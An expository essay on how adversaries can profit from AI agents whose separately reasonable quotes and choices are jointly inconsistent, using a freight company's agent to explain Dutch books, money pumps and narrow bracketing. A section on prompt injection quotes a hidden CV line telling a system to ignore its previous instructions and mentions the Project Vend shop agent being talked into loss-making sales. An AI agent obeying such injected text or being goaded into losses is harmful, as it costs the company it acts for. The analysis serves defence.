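# How adversaries exploit AI agents whose separate commitments are jointly inconsistent

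## What it means for separate commitments to be jointly inconsistent

An AI agent here means an AI system that quotes prices, trades, negotiates or makes promises on someone's behalf. One agent can hold thousands of conversations in a day and make commitments in each. Its commitments are jointly inconsistent when each is acceptable alone but the whole set loses money in every outcome, does worse than another set the agent could have chosen, or contains promises that can't all be kept. Someone who notices the conflict can deal with the agent on both sides of it and keep the difference. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out the best-known version of this idea in the 1920s and 1930s, for people who place bets.

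### A freight company's agent

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to deal with its customers and with the outside hauliers it hires. The agent agrees on freight prices with both groups and promises delivery slots at the company's warehouse. It also sells late-delivery cover, a contract that pays the customer a fixed sum if a load arrives late. The agent handles each conversation, or session, without knowledge of the others.

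The company is the principal, meaning that the agent acts for it and it bears the losses. A counterparty is whoever is on the other side of a deal, and it may have an agent too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment, for example, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. A commitment is any quote, bet, trade or promise that the other side can hold the agent or the company to, such as a quote that stays open until five o'clock. A remark that prices may fall next month doesn't count. Most of the freight company's counterparties only want to ship something. An adversary is a counterparty who looks for inconsistencies in the agent's commitments.

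In the first example, late-delivery cover, a shipper asks the price of a contract that pays $1,000 if a load arrives after noon on Friday. The agent puts the chance of that at 30 percent and asks for $300. In another session, a shopkeeper who has bought substitute stock, and will have too much if the same load arrives on time, asks for a contract that pays $1,000 if it arrives by noon on Friday. The agent puts the chance of that at 65 percent and asks for $650. Both prices are reasonable on their own. The first implies a 30 percent chance that the load will be late and the second implies 35 percent, and an experienced dispatcher might hesitate between the two. But an adversary who buys both contracts pays $950 and collects $1,000 whether or not the load is late. The company loses $50 for certain, or $500 if the adversary buys ten of each.

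The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the reverse case, in which a bettor pays 51 cents for each side of a one-dollar bet and so spends $1.02 to get back $1. The freight agent is selling instead of buying, so it loses when its prices add up to too little. To compare such cases, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) computes the guaranteed profit, which is the most an adversary can be sure to win per dollar staked. The stake on a contract is the sum it can pay out. The stakes on the two freight contracts total $2,000, so the guaranteed profit is 2.5 cents per dollar.

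A real seller would add a margin. If it adds 10 percent to both prices, the pair costs $1,045 and the adversary loses $45. Small conflicts therefore do no harm to a company with wide enough margins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person with inconsistent odds also loses nothing until the bets are placed and settled, and can always refuse to bet. A company gives up much of that protection when it puts an agent online to answer every request for a quote and honours the quotes.

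An agent's freight pricing can be inconsistent without guaranteeing a loss. Suppose strikers have closed a port, and the agent puts the chance that it reopens by Friday at 25 percent. A shipper with goods for a waiting vessel offers to pay the company a premium of either $240 whatever happens or $1,000 only if the port reopens by Friday. The agent takes the $240. In another session, a haulier offers the company a choice between a flat $750 waiting charge and a $1,000 charge that is waived if the port reopens by Friday. The agent chooses the $1,000 charge. Each decision is easy to defend on its own, because ordinary caution favours the certain $240 and many people will take a risk to avoid a loss. The problem appears only when the results of the two decisions are added together.

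| What the agent accepts | Port reopens by Friday | Port stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| $240 premium, and the $1,000 charge with a waiver | gain of $240 | loss of $760 |
| $1,000 premium only if the port reopens, and the flat $750 charge | gain of $250 | loss of $750 |

The agent chose the upper row, although the lower row is $10 better in both outcomes. The company may still come out ahead, since it gains $240 if the port reopens, but it ends up with $10 less than it could have had. If the shipper and the haulier have the same owner, that owner gets the $10. The amounts come from *AD BC problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong that sets out the puzzle with plain gambles. Economists call this habit narrow bracketing, which means making each choice without considering the others it will be combined with. People also do this, and *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker,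 2009) reports a laboratory experiment with real money in which 28 percent of participants picked a combination that was worse than another one available to them.

Commitments can be jointly inconsistent without involving probabilities, as the delivery slots show. The warehouse has one dock free at eight on Friday morning, and three customers ask for it within the same minute. In each session the agent checks the calendar, finds the dock free and promises it. The company can keep only one of these promises, so if it pays $400 for a missed slot, it now owes $800. An adversary with a single load could make all three bookings under different names, deliver the load and still collect the $800, provided the company pays without checking that the other two loads exist. Better forecasting would not have helped, because every answer was correct when the agent gave it.

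Economists and philosophers have names for ways to profit from such conflicts. Arbitrage is a combination of trades that makes a profit in every outcome because prices conflict. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose the agent money in every outcome, even though it considers the price of each bet fair. The two late-delivery contracts are an example. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. For example, a freight agent might pay $20 to move from a Monday slot to a Tuesday one, $20 to move from Tuesday to Wednesday, and $20 to move from Wednesday back to Monday. After one round, it has its Monday slot again and is $60 poorer.

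### Why AI agents are exposed

Human sales staff also make conflicting promises, but a company can deploy an AI agent on a scale that no sales office reaches. The running example is close to current practice. C.H. Robinson (2026), a large logistics company, reports that it has hundreds of AI agents, delivers price quotes in 32 seconds and has automated appointments across 42,000 locations. In 2025 it reported that its quoting agent alone had produced more than a million quotes. These self-reported figures show how many separate commitments a freight business can now make. They aren't evidence that C.H. Robinson itself is vulnerable, since the company also says that a central planning system coordinates its agents.

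Copying an AI negotiator costs little, so a buyer can assign many of them to a single purchase. *Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) studies such a buyer, who risks having several sellers accept at nearly the same moment. The study uses a mathematical model and simulations, without any language models. It helps explain why a company would knowingly take that risk, because each extra negotiator raises the chance of finding an acceptable seller and the buyer can offer less to each one. The freight company has a similar reason to answer a hundred customers at once instead of making ninety-nine of them wait.

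The copies often share no memory. Andrews and Sarkar put each of their questions to a model in a fresh session to imitate a service whose users' questions arrive with no common context. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes the standard victim of a money pump as someone who makes every choice as if it were the only one. He grants the old philosophical objection that the standard pump fails against a person with foresight, who sees where the trades are leading and stops. But an agent needs to know that more trades are coming to use foresight. The freight company's agent has no way to find this out in its separate sessions, so it judges each offer alone.

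Gustafsson adds that losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. That seems right for the late-delivery cover, because the adversary has both quotes, while the agent has only one in each session and could not work out the other price by thinking more carefully. On this view, the fault lies mostly with the company's decision to let sessions make commitments on its behalf without a shared record.

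Even with a common record, an agent might lose track of its commitments. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) contains transcripts of language-model agents dividing up wood, stone and gold, and some of them lose track of a deal within a single negotiation. In one game, an agent proposed to take two units of stone and eight of wood, and its partner agreed. The agent then submitted a claim for ten units of wood, without mentioning the agreement in its written reasoning. These individual examples don't show how often agents fail this way, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent will honour a promise just because the promise is in its context.

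Answers also shift with wording. A customer who wants cover "if the load is late" and one who wants it "if the load misses the Friday noon deadline" are asking for the same contract, so they should get the same price. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether a language model's probabilities attach to events or to the phrases that describe them. Irrelevant remarks can matter too. Andrews and Sarkar found that the answers of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, conflicted more when the person asking mentioned a phone battery at 70 percent. Nobody could trade on those answers, so the result measures conflict, not money lost. If an agent with the same weakness quoted real prices, an adversary could keep rephrasing a request until the price moved.

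Probing of this kind should cost little, since quotes are usually free to request. An adversary could set up twenty customer accounts, ask for ten quotes from each, record all two hundred and buy only the pair that conflicts most. Within the sessions, the agent would see twenty unrelated customers, most of whom decided not to buy, which is common. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, so it is an inference from how quoting works. The method would work less well against a company that checks who its customers are.

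The same gap appears in most of the evidence, which comes from decision theory, markets and experiments with language models. Decision theory can prove that a set of prices or preferences is exploitable, but not that anyone will exploit it. Market records can show real profits from conflicting prices, but those trades were made under different rules from those of a freight company's chat window. Many of the language-model experiments measure how much a model's answers disagree, with no adversary present. Few studies directly test one adversary working on one agent across many separate sessions.

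### Prompt injection and single bad bargains

Prompt injection is probably the most familiar attack on AI agents. An outsider takes control of an agent by putting instructions in text that it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the language model receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's text together, and current models enforce no firm boundary between the two. David C doubts that developers will ever completely eliminate the vulnerability.

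A dishonest shipper could do the same to the freight agent by writing an instruction in a cargo manifest to quote one dollar. Anyone who read the session log would find the instruction. The adversary who buys both late-delivery contracts hides nothing and gives the agent no orders. Honest customers also make each of these requests, and the agent handles each one as the company intended, so a filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions would find none. The two attacks can occur together, since an adversary could use an injected instruction to obtain one half of a conflicting pair. But even a company that had solved prompt injection would still owe $1,000 on contracts it had sold for $950.

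Jointly inconsistent commitments also differ from a single bad bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of the language model Claude ran a small office shop, and employees goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Customers also talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Anyone who compared one of those sales with what the shop had paid for the item would see the mistake. The remedy is an agent that bargains better, or a rule against selling below cost.

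The shop's staff discount is a closer case. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, which seems like a normal perk in any one conversation. But an employee pointed out that Anthropic employees made up 99 percent of the customers, so nearly everybody was getting the lower price. Even so, a manager who knew the customer list could have objected after reading about a single sale. With the late-delivery cover, neither quote alone gives a manager grounds to object. Even one who knows the load, the road and the driver could approve the $300 quote one day and the $650 quote the next.

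## Prices that are fair one by one and a sure loss together

Anyone holding both the $300 and $650 quotes for late-delivery cover can check that they conflict, because a load is either late or not and the two prices should add up to $1,000. Conflicts among three prices are harder to see. Suppose the freight company also sells arrival cover to customers who would have to hire an unloading crew. This cover pays $1,000 if a load arrives on a named day. To pass on a risk, the company buys the same cover from traders at the prices it charges. One session prices cover for arrival on Monday at $400, another prices Tuesday at $380, and a third prices "Monday or Tuesday" at $820.

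An adversary buys the Monday and Tuesday contracts for a total of $780 and sells the company the either-day contract for $820. The adversary keeps the $40 difference, because the payouts cancel out regardless of the load.

| | Arrives Monday | Arrives Tuesday | Arrives on neither day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday contract pays the adversary | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Tuesday contract pays the adversary | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
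| Adversary pays on the either-day contract | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Premiums left over | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Adversary's profit | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Any two of these prices are compatible, so a supervisor who compared the quotes in pairs would find nothing wrong. For example, a load can have a 40 percent chance of arriving on Monday and a 38 percent chance of arriving on Tuesday, or a 40 percent chance of arriving on Monday and an 82 percent chance of arriving on one of the two days.

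The adversary doesn't need a company that buys cover. If the agent sells a contract on "arrives on neither day" for $180, which is consistent with its $820 price for the two days, the adversary can buy all three single contracts for $960 and collect $1,000.

### De Finetti's theorem

Per dollar of payout, the three quotes are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.82. A list of prices is coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to the outcomes produces every price on it. By de Finetti's theorem, the prices of any finite list of claims with known logical links are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

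The proof that coherent prices can't be exploited for a sure loss is short. Every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero under the probabilities behind them, so any combination of the bets also averages zero and can't win in every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this half of the theorem to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. For the other half, that incoherent prices can be exploited, the encyclopedia shows how to exploit a violation of each rule of probability. The Monday and Tuesday trades use its method for the rule that the probability of either of two incompatible events happening is the sum of their probabilities. An agent that sells a contract on a certainty for less than its full payout is easier to exploit, since the adversary only has to buy it.

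The theorem assumes that the agent will take either side of a bet at its stated price and that the adversary chooses the side and the size. Philosophers call this forced betting, and a company that posts binding quotes for buying and selling is in much the same position.

The adversary needs to know only the prices and how the claims are linked. For the same reason, coherence is weak evidence of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. The freight agent would also be coherent if it priced Monday at 0.90, Tuesday at 0.05 and the two days together at 0.95, even if half its loads arrive on Wednesday. A well-informed customer would make money from those prices on average, but nobody could be sure of a profit on any one load.

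### The size of the guaranteed profit

The guaranteed profit, as Andrews and Sarkar define it, is

max over b with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- i numbers the claims and j numbers the possible outcomes. Here there are three claims and three outcomes.
- pᵢ is the agent's price for claim i per dollar of payout.
- Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i pays out in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't.
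- bᵢ is the adversary's stake on claim i, which is positive when the adversary buys and negative when it sells. The sizes of the stakes, ignoring their signs, may total at most 1.

The product bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) is therefore the adversary's gain or loss on claim i in outcome j. The sum is its total in that outcome, "min" selects its worst outcome, and "max" finds the stakes that make the worst outcome as good as possible.

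In the example, the best stakes are one third on Monday, one third on Tuesday and minus one third on the either-day contract. If the load arrives on Monday, the adversary gains ⅓(1 − 0.40) + ⅓(0 − 0.38) − ⅓(1 − 0.82) = 0.0133. The other two outcomes give the same gain. This agrees with the table, where the adversary made $40 on stakes of $3,000. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear limits, can find the best stakes, but the computation grows quickly as additional claims multiply the possible outcomes.

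The three prices are lightly rounded from real answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked a language model about ranges for a stock's return, and it gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined. The guaranteed profit on the unrounded figures is 0.0111.

Without the limit on total stakes, the formula would have no finite answer for incoherent prices, because an adversary could double every bet and double the profit. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* records only whether a Dutch book exists. An older solution divides the sure loss by some measure of the money committed. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides it by the amount that one side or the other puts in escrow, which gives two different rates. The meaning of such a rate depends on the divisor. The 1.33 cents per dollar staked isn't a return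 on the adversary's own money, because in this example the adversary collects more in premiums than it pays.

The guaranteed profit also equals the smallest amount d for which the agent could make its prices coherent by moving each one by at most d. Raising the Monday and Tuesday prices by 0.0133 gives 0.4133 and 0.3933, and lowering the either-day price by the same amount gives 0.8067, which is their sum apart from rounding. A smaller d wouldn't work, because three moves of less than 0.0133 each can't close the gap of 0.04.

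To see why the two numbers always agree, suppose that each price in a coherent list is within d of the agent's price for the same claim. Under the probabilities behind that list, the adversary's average gain on a claim is its stake times the difference between the coherent price and the agent's price, which is at most d per dollar staked. The adversary's worst outcome can't be better than its average, so no set of bets guarantees more than d per dollar staked.

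Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some set of bets does guarantee that much. In their game, the adversary chooses stakes, and an opponent chooses the outcome probabilities to try to keep the adversary's average gain low. By the theorem, the result is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent moves first, the adversary does best by putting its whole stake on the claim whose price is furthest from its probability, and it gains exactly that difference. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the probabilities that make the largest difference as small as possible, and these are the nearest coherent price list.

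If the freight company keeps every session's quotes within one cent per dollar of a common coherent list, no adversary can be sure of making more than one cent per dollar staked, however many sessions it opens. A one-cent margin on every purchase and sale would then remove the sure profit.

The simplest case is a violation of the law of one price. If two sessions price the same claim differently, an adversary can buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one, and profit whatever the outcome. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked is half the price difference, because the stake is split equally between two contracts. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes an example from the documentation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The model gave one question 0.22 when the user asked for a probability,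 but gave "yes" 0.01 when the user posed the same question as a choice between yes and no. Had the model been trading at those prices, an adversary could have guaranteed a profit of 10.5 cents per dollar staked. The documentation advised users not to expect separate answers to be arithmetically consistent, and the company later removed the example.

The sure profit depends on the adversary having the right table of outcomes. Suppose the single-day contracts count a load as arrived when it reaches the gate, while the either-day contract counts it only once the crew has unloaded it. A truck that reaches the gate late on Tuesday might then trigger the Tuesday contract but not the either-day one. The adversary would gain an extra $1,000, but the opposite mismatch would cost it the same amount. Small differences in contract wording can therefore turn a sure profit into a gamble.

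### Prices that change overnight

An adversary can also exploit an agent across sessions on different days. The agent's prices should change with news, but today's price should equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by how likely the agent now thinks each one is.

Suppose the agent sees a 50 percent chance of a storm warning tomorrow. It puts the chance of a late load at 60 percent if the warning comes and 30 percent if it doesn't, so it charges $450 today for $1,000 of late-delivery cover. Tomorrow it should charge $600 if the warning comes and $300 if it doesn't, but suppose it overreacts to warnings and will charge $800 instead of $600.

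The philosopher David Lewis worked out how to exploit an agent like this, and Paul Teller first reported the argument in 1973. As laid out by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it uses three trades today and a possible fourth tomorrow. With the directions and figures fitted to the freight agent, the adversary does the following today:

- It buys, for $300, a contract that pays $1,000 if there is a warning and the load is late.
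- It buys, for $300, a contract that pays $600 if there is no warning.
- It sells the agent, for $100, a contract that pays $200 if there is a warning.

Each price is fair by the agent's probabilities today. The adversary has spent $500. If no warning comes, it collects $600. If a warning comes, it pays the agent $200, but its contract on a late load becomes ordinary late-delivery cover, which the adversary can sell back for $800. Either way, the adversary gains $100, which is the $200 overreaction multiplied by the 50 percent chance of a warning.

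The adversary has to know today how the agent will respond tomorrow. Bas van Fraassen objected that the construction therefore works only against someone who has settled on a faulty rule in advance, not against someone who changes their mind. An AI agent may be more exposed than a person because the same model with the same instructions will probably handle tomorrow's warning, and an adversary could have recorded the prices it quoted after earlier warnings.

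The possible pieces of news must also be mutually exclusive. If they overlap, even an agent that updates by the textbook rule can face a sure loss, as the encyclopedia reports, citing Gallow (2019). For example, the company might know that tomorrow it will hear either that truck A has broken down or that truck B has, but not both, even though both may have broken down. Either message makes it more likely that both trucks are out of action, so the price of cover against a double breakdown is bound to rise. An adversary can buy that cover today and sell it back tomorrow at a profit.

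Forgetting has a similar effect, and for separate sessions it may matter more than faulty updating. The encyclopedia gives William Talbott's example of a woman who ate spaghetti last night and is nearly certain of it, but expects that in a year she will put the chance at only one in ten. She would be foolish to lower her confidence now to match. In the freight company, today's session might have a record that a driver has already passed the mountain road, and so price late-delivery cover at $100. Tomorrow's session lacks that record and prices it at the usual $300. An adversary who buys today and sells tomorrow makes $200, even though each session priced the contract sensibly given the information it had.

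Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much an adversary can extract from a single update. They compare a model's current prediction with the average of the predictions it will make after the news, weighted by the probability it now gives each piece of news. D is the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. The freight agent now puts the chance of a late load at 0.45. Its future predictions average 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.55, so D is 0.10.

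Their version needs only three trades. Against the freight agent, the adversary buys late-delivery cover from the agent today for $450. It also sells the agent, for $550, a contract that pays whatever the agent's price for that cover is tomorrow. Tomorrow the adversary pays the agent that price under the contract and sells the cover back to the agent for the same amount. Those two payments cancel, so the adversary keeps the $100 difference from today's trades.

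Reason and colleagues assume that the agent's wealth must always cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, without counting contracts it holds. Under that rule, the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of initial wealth. If the freight company starts with $1,100 and loses $100, it has $1,000 left, just enough to pay out the $1,000 of cover it sold. It has lost 0.10/1.10, or 9.1 percent, of its initial wealth.

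The proof that no other set of trades does better uses two limits. A sure loss L can be at most D times the spread between the best and worst payoffs on the contracts traded before the news, and the liability rule caps that spread at 1 − L of initial wealth. So L is at most D(1 − L), which means L is at most D/(1 + D). Since D can't exceed 1, one update can never cost the agent more than half of its wealth. Repeated losses can exceed that limit. If the freight agent overreacted to the same degree ten times and an adversary took the maximum each time, about 39 percent of the company's money would remain.

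Reason and colleagues measured how far real models depart from this standard by testing statistical and machine-learning models, but no language models, on eight public datasets, including California house prices and German credit applications. Nobody traded against the models. In each round, a model generated new data from its own predictions, updated on that data and predicted again. Because D is hard to estimate without bias, they used a different score, which divides the squared systematic drift in the predictions by how much the predictions vary from round to round. A score of 1 means the two quantities are equal.

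Models that update exactly by the rules of probability scored zero, apart from sampling noise. CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had a median score of 0.90 on the three datasets with numerical outcomes. BART, another tree-based method, scored 0.71. Much of BART's drift came from randomness rather than learning, since rerunning it with fresh random seeds and no new data produced a slightly larger squared discrepancy than an update did. A freight agent with this problem could quote a different price tomorrow without receiving any new information.

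Good forecasters can still revise their predictions incoherently. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of the eight datasets in one of its two versions. Yet on every classification dataset, its incoherence score was at least roughly ten times higher than that of a simpler, nearly coherent method. These scores can't be converted into a loss in dollars. Reason and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar incoherence when language models learn from examples in a prompt.

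### Schick's objection

Every construction so far assumes that an agent willing to make each trade alone will make them all. The philosopher Frederic Schick challenged this assumption in 1986. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) illustrates the objection with a traveller who has $2, needs $1 for the bus and would prefer a $6 cab. The traveller would risk $1 on a die showing six for the chance to win $6, and would accept the same bet on a five. Taking both bets would put the bus fare at risk, so the traveller can refuse the pair without being irrational.

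The objection works against the arrival-cover trades if the agent remembers what it has sold. After selling the Monday contract for $400, it would charge $420 for the Tuesday contract instead of $380, because it values the two days together at $820. The adversary would then pay $820 for the two contracts and receive $820 for the either-day one. The agent would lose nothing, and it could still truthfully say that $400, $380 and $820 are its prices for each contract on its own.

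Armendt replies that the Monday and Tuesday contracts together pay exactly what the either-day contract pays, so an agent that values them differently is valuing one thing in two ways. He calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". But he concedes that this doesn't settle the matter, because an agent can price the package consistently even if its separate prices don't add up to the package price. He then argues that the usual reason for such a gap, a fear of compounded losses, would apply equally to doubling the stake on a single bet. Anyone who assumes that odds don't depend on the size of the stake has therefore already set that fear aside. Armendt presents this argument as a consideration rather than a proof.

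That fear doesn't explain the freight prices. The load can't arrive on both days, so the company never pays twice, and a cautious seller would charge less for the package than for its parts, but the agent values the package more highly. Armendt finds few plausible examples of this, though he mentions people who overpay for broad insurance compared with two narrower policies. An agent that picked up this habit from its customers might well value either-day cover at $820. Selling at that price would do no harm, but the agent should not also buy at it.

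The objection gives the company little protection when the sales happen in separate sessions. The session that sells the Tuesday contract has no record of the Monday sale, and the adversary doesn't reveal it, so the session charges $380 instead of $420. Armendt set aside the version of the objection in which the bets come one after another, because the Dutch book argument concerns beliefs held at one moment. But that version matters for a company that trades through many sessions, and the company can adjust the second price only if it has a record of the first sale.

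By Schick's argument, the loss does not necessarily show that the agent's valuations are irrational, since the same agent might have refused or repriced the contracts as a package. Even across separate sessions, the agent can adjust its price if the adversary uses one account and the company shows each session that account's open contracts. Andrews and Sarkar found some evidence that seeing related claims together helps, as one model's conflicts almost disappeared when a single query contained all the claims. However, that model was setting prices from scratch and had not already sold anything.

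The traveller's problem also becomes a real danger when sessions are separate, because nobody can refuse the pair. Suppose fifty customers have loads on the same ferry, and in fifty sessions the agent sells each of them $1,000 of late-delivery cover for $300. If the chance of a cancelled sailing is 30 percent, every price is fair and the whole list is coherent. But the company keeps $15,000 if the ferry sails and loses $35,000 if it doesn't. Its owners might have refused that gamble if they had seen all fifty contracts at once.

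## Choices made one at a time: preference cycles and dominated combinations

An adversary can profit from an agent's choices, such as picking one haulier over another or a certain payment over a risky one, without asking it for a price quote. The agent may lose because its preferences form a cycle or, even when they are well ordered, because it applies them to one deal at a time.

### A money pump with three hauliers

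Suppose the freight agent books the cheaper of two hauliers if their offers differ by more than $50, and the more punctual one otherwise. Many dispatchers would find this sensible, since saving a few dollars isn't worth a late load but a large saving may be. Three hauliers are available for one load.

| Haulier | Price | Loads delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,080 | 96 percent |
| B | $1,040 | 92 percent |
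| C | $1,000 | 88 percent |

The agent prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the $40 saving doesn't outweigh better punctuality. But it prefers C to A, because an $80 saving does outweigh it.

The company has booked A, and a broker who controls all three bookings offers to replace it with C for a $10 fee. C would then cost $1,010, $70 less than A, so the agent agrees. The broker next offers B for another $10. B would cost $1,050, only $50 more than C, so the agent takes the more punctual haulier. Finally, the broker offers A for $10. A would cost $1,090, again $50 more than the current booking, and the agent agrees. The company pays a haulier only when the truck runs, so it loses only the fees. It now has its original booking and is $30 poorer, and fifty rounds would cost it $1,500.

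In Gustafsson (2022), the standard pump runs in the same order, from A to C to B and back to A, but the agent pays only for the last swap. An agent that put a fixed dollar value on each point of punctuality would rank the three hauliers in a single order, so the pump would not work on it.

An agent can avoid this cycle by reasoning backwards if it knows that all three offers are coming and that a refusal ends them. Once it holds B, it will pay to get A. So when it holds C and the broker offers B, accepting means ending up with A for $1,100, including the two remaining fees. C costs $1,000, so the agent refuses. It can safely accept the first swap, and the company pays $10 for a haulier it prefers to the one it had.

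Memory without foresight helps less, though it does prevent a second round of swaps. An agent that remembers starting with A can refuse the last swap, but by then it has spent $20 and holds B, which it likes less than A.

*Money-Pump Arguments* points out that other pumps work against agents that think ahead. The broker can build one with the three hauliers. The company holds A, and the broker announces the offers in advance. The company can pay $10 now to keep A and receive no further offers. Otherwise the broker will offer a free exchange of A for B and, if the agent declines, a free exchange of A for C. An agent that thinks ahead knows that it would take C at the last step. It would therefore take B at the step before, since it prefers B to C. Its choice now is between B and A with a $10 fee, and it pays the $10, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

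Philosophers have also suggested that an agent could adopt a plan, such as keeping A whatever the broker offers, and stick to it. Gustafsson rejects this defence too. One difficulty in the example is that the agent prefers C to A but has to turn down C when the broker offers it.

Most of these defences fail if a fresh session handles each swap. The session offered B sees a booking with C and a broker who wants $10. It doesn't know that the company held A an hour ago, so it can't notice the cycle, and it can't use foresight without knowing that an offer of A will follow. One session's plan doesn't bind the next. The company gains in one respect, since the $10 offer to keep A now fails. A session that expects no further offers has no reason to pay to avoid them.

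A rule carries over between sessions if the company writes it into every session's instructions. "Never pay to change a confirmed booking" would stop the broker even if the agent had no memory, though it would also block changes that the company needs.

### Losing without a cycle

An agent can lose in this way even if its preferences aren't circular. The closed-port example adapts a puzzle that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which people face two choices together. With the stakes scaled down, the first choice is between a sure gain of $2.40 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $10. The second is between a sure loss of $7.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing $10.

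Most people take the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Adding up the results shows that this combination is dominated by another they could have chosen.

| Combination | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | gain of $2.40 | loss of $7.60 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | gain of $2.50 | loss of $7.50 |

The popular combination, in the upper row, is exactly 10 cents worse than the lower row at both the good result and the bad one. In the example of the closed port, a single event settled both gambles, so the company could compare its options event by event. Here separate draws settle the gambles, so a person who took the lower row could still be unlucky on a day when the upper row would have paid off. But the chances of the good and bad results are the same in both rows, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason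 to choose the upper row. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 60 percent of participants chose the worse combination for small real stakes and 73 percent for large imaginary ones.

Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that this puzzle is one case of a general rule about risk premiums. An agent's risk premium is the amount of average value it would give up to avoid a gamble. For example, an agent that would swap a 50 percent chance of $1,000 for $470, but no less, has a risk premium of $30 for that gamble. They showed that if adding a fixed sum to every payoff changes the risk premium by more than some amount δ, there is a pair of independent choices in which a narrow bracketer ends up with a combination that is worse by δ.

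Suppose an agent's risk premium is $30 for a 50 percent chance of $1,000 but only $10 when $5,000 is added to both outcomes, because it is less cautious when it is sure of a large sum. In one session, it is offered either $475 or the 50 percent chance of $1,000, and it takes the $475. In another, it is offered either $5,485 or an even chance of $5,000 and $6,000, and it takes the gamble. Its combined winnings are either $5,475 or $6,475. The opposite choices would have yielded $5,485 or $6,485 with the same odds, which is $10 more in either case. The agent gave up $25 in expected value to avoid the risk in the first session, when avoiding the same risk in the second would have meant giving up only $15. The agent is risk-averse in both sessions, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who sought risk when they faced losses.

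The exception is constant absolute risk aversion, which means that adding a fixed sum to every payoff never changes the risk premium. The expected-utility maximisers with this property are those whose utility has the form a − b·exp(−rx), where x is the change in wealth and r sets the degree of caution, and those that maximise average money. Such an agent should make the same choice whatever other independent risks it faces, so it loses nothing by ignoring them.

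But the exception covers only independent gambles, and many of a freight company's risks are linked. Suppose the agent's risk premium for an even chance of $1,000 is always $30. In one session, it chooses between $475 and a contract that pays $1,000 if a storm closes a mountain pass. In another, it chooses between $475 and a contract that pays $1,000 if the pass stays open. It takes the $475 both times, so the company gets $950, when the two contracts together would have paid $1,000 for certain. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that de Finetti's theorem, restated for narrow bracketers, implies that any agent that isn't risk-neutral can lose like this when gambles are linked.

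A company could therefore tell every session to maximise the money it makes on average and ignore risk. This would prevent these traps if the sessions also agreed on the probabilities. But it would leave the company exposed to the fifty contracts on a single ferry, because an agent indifferent to risk would sell them all.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also calculated how much money one mistake can cost. For a given range of gains and losses, they compare the agent's utility curve with the closest curve that has constant absolute risk aversion. K is the widest horizontal gap between the two curves, measured in money. They proved that some pair of choices within that range costs the agent at least K, to within an arbitrarily small amount. K is a lower bound on the worst loss, so an adversary who finds the right pair may take more. For most utility functions economists use, K grows without limit as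 the range widens. Rabin and Weizsäcker doubt that people would bracket narrowly when very large sums are at stake, but an agent whose sessions share no information can't combine choices across them, however large the stakes.

Partial attention to the total isn't a complete defence either. A third result covers someone who cares mostly about the combined outcome but gives some weight to each gamble by itself. Unless absolute risk aversion is constant, some pair of choices leads to a dominated combination, however small that weight is. A dominated combination is one that is worse than another available combination at every level of luck. The theorems don't establish how often such pairs come up in ordinary business. But for a freight agent that makes thousands of varied choices a day, one bad pair is enough to make the overall result worse than it could have been, and an adversary can supply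 that pair.

### How people bracket

In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory experiment, 190 people, mostly students, faced versions of Tversky and Kahneman's puzzle with the sums in pounds. Of the 53 who played for real money and made the two choices separately, 28 percent chose the dominated combination. Another 45 chose among the four combinations with the sums added up, and none chose the dominated one. When the stakes were imaginary and a hundred times larger, 54 percent of those who made the choices separately chose it. In a survey of the American public with similarly large imaginary stakes, 66 percent chose the dominated combination when they made the choices separately and 6 percent when they saw the combined results.

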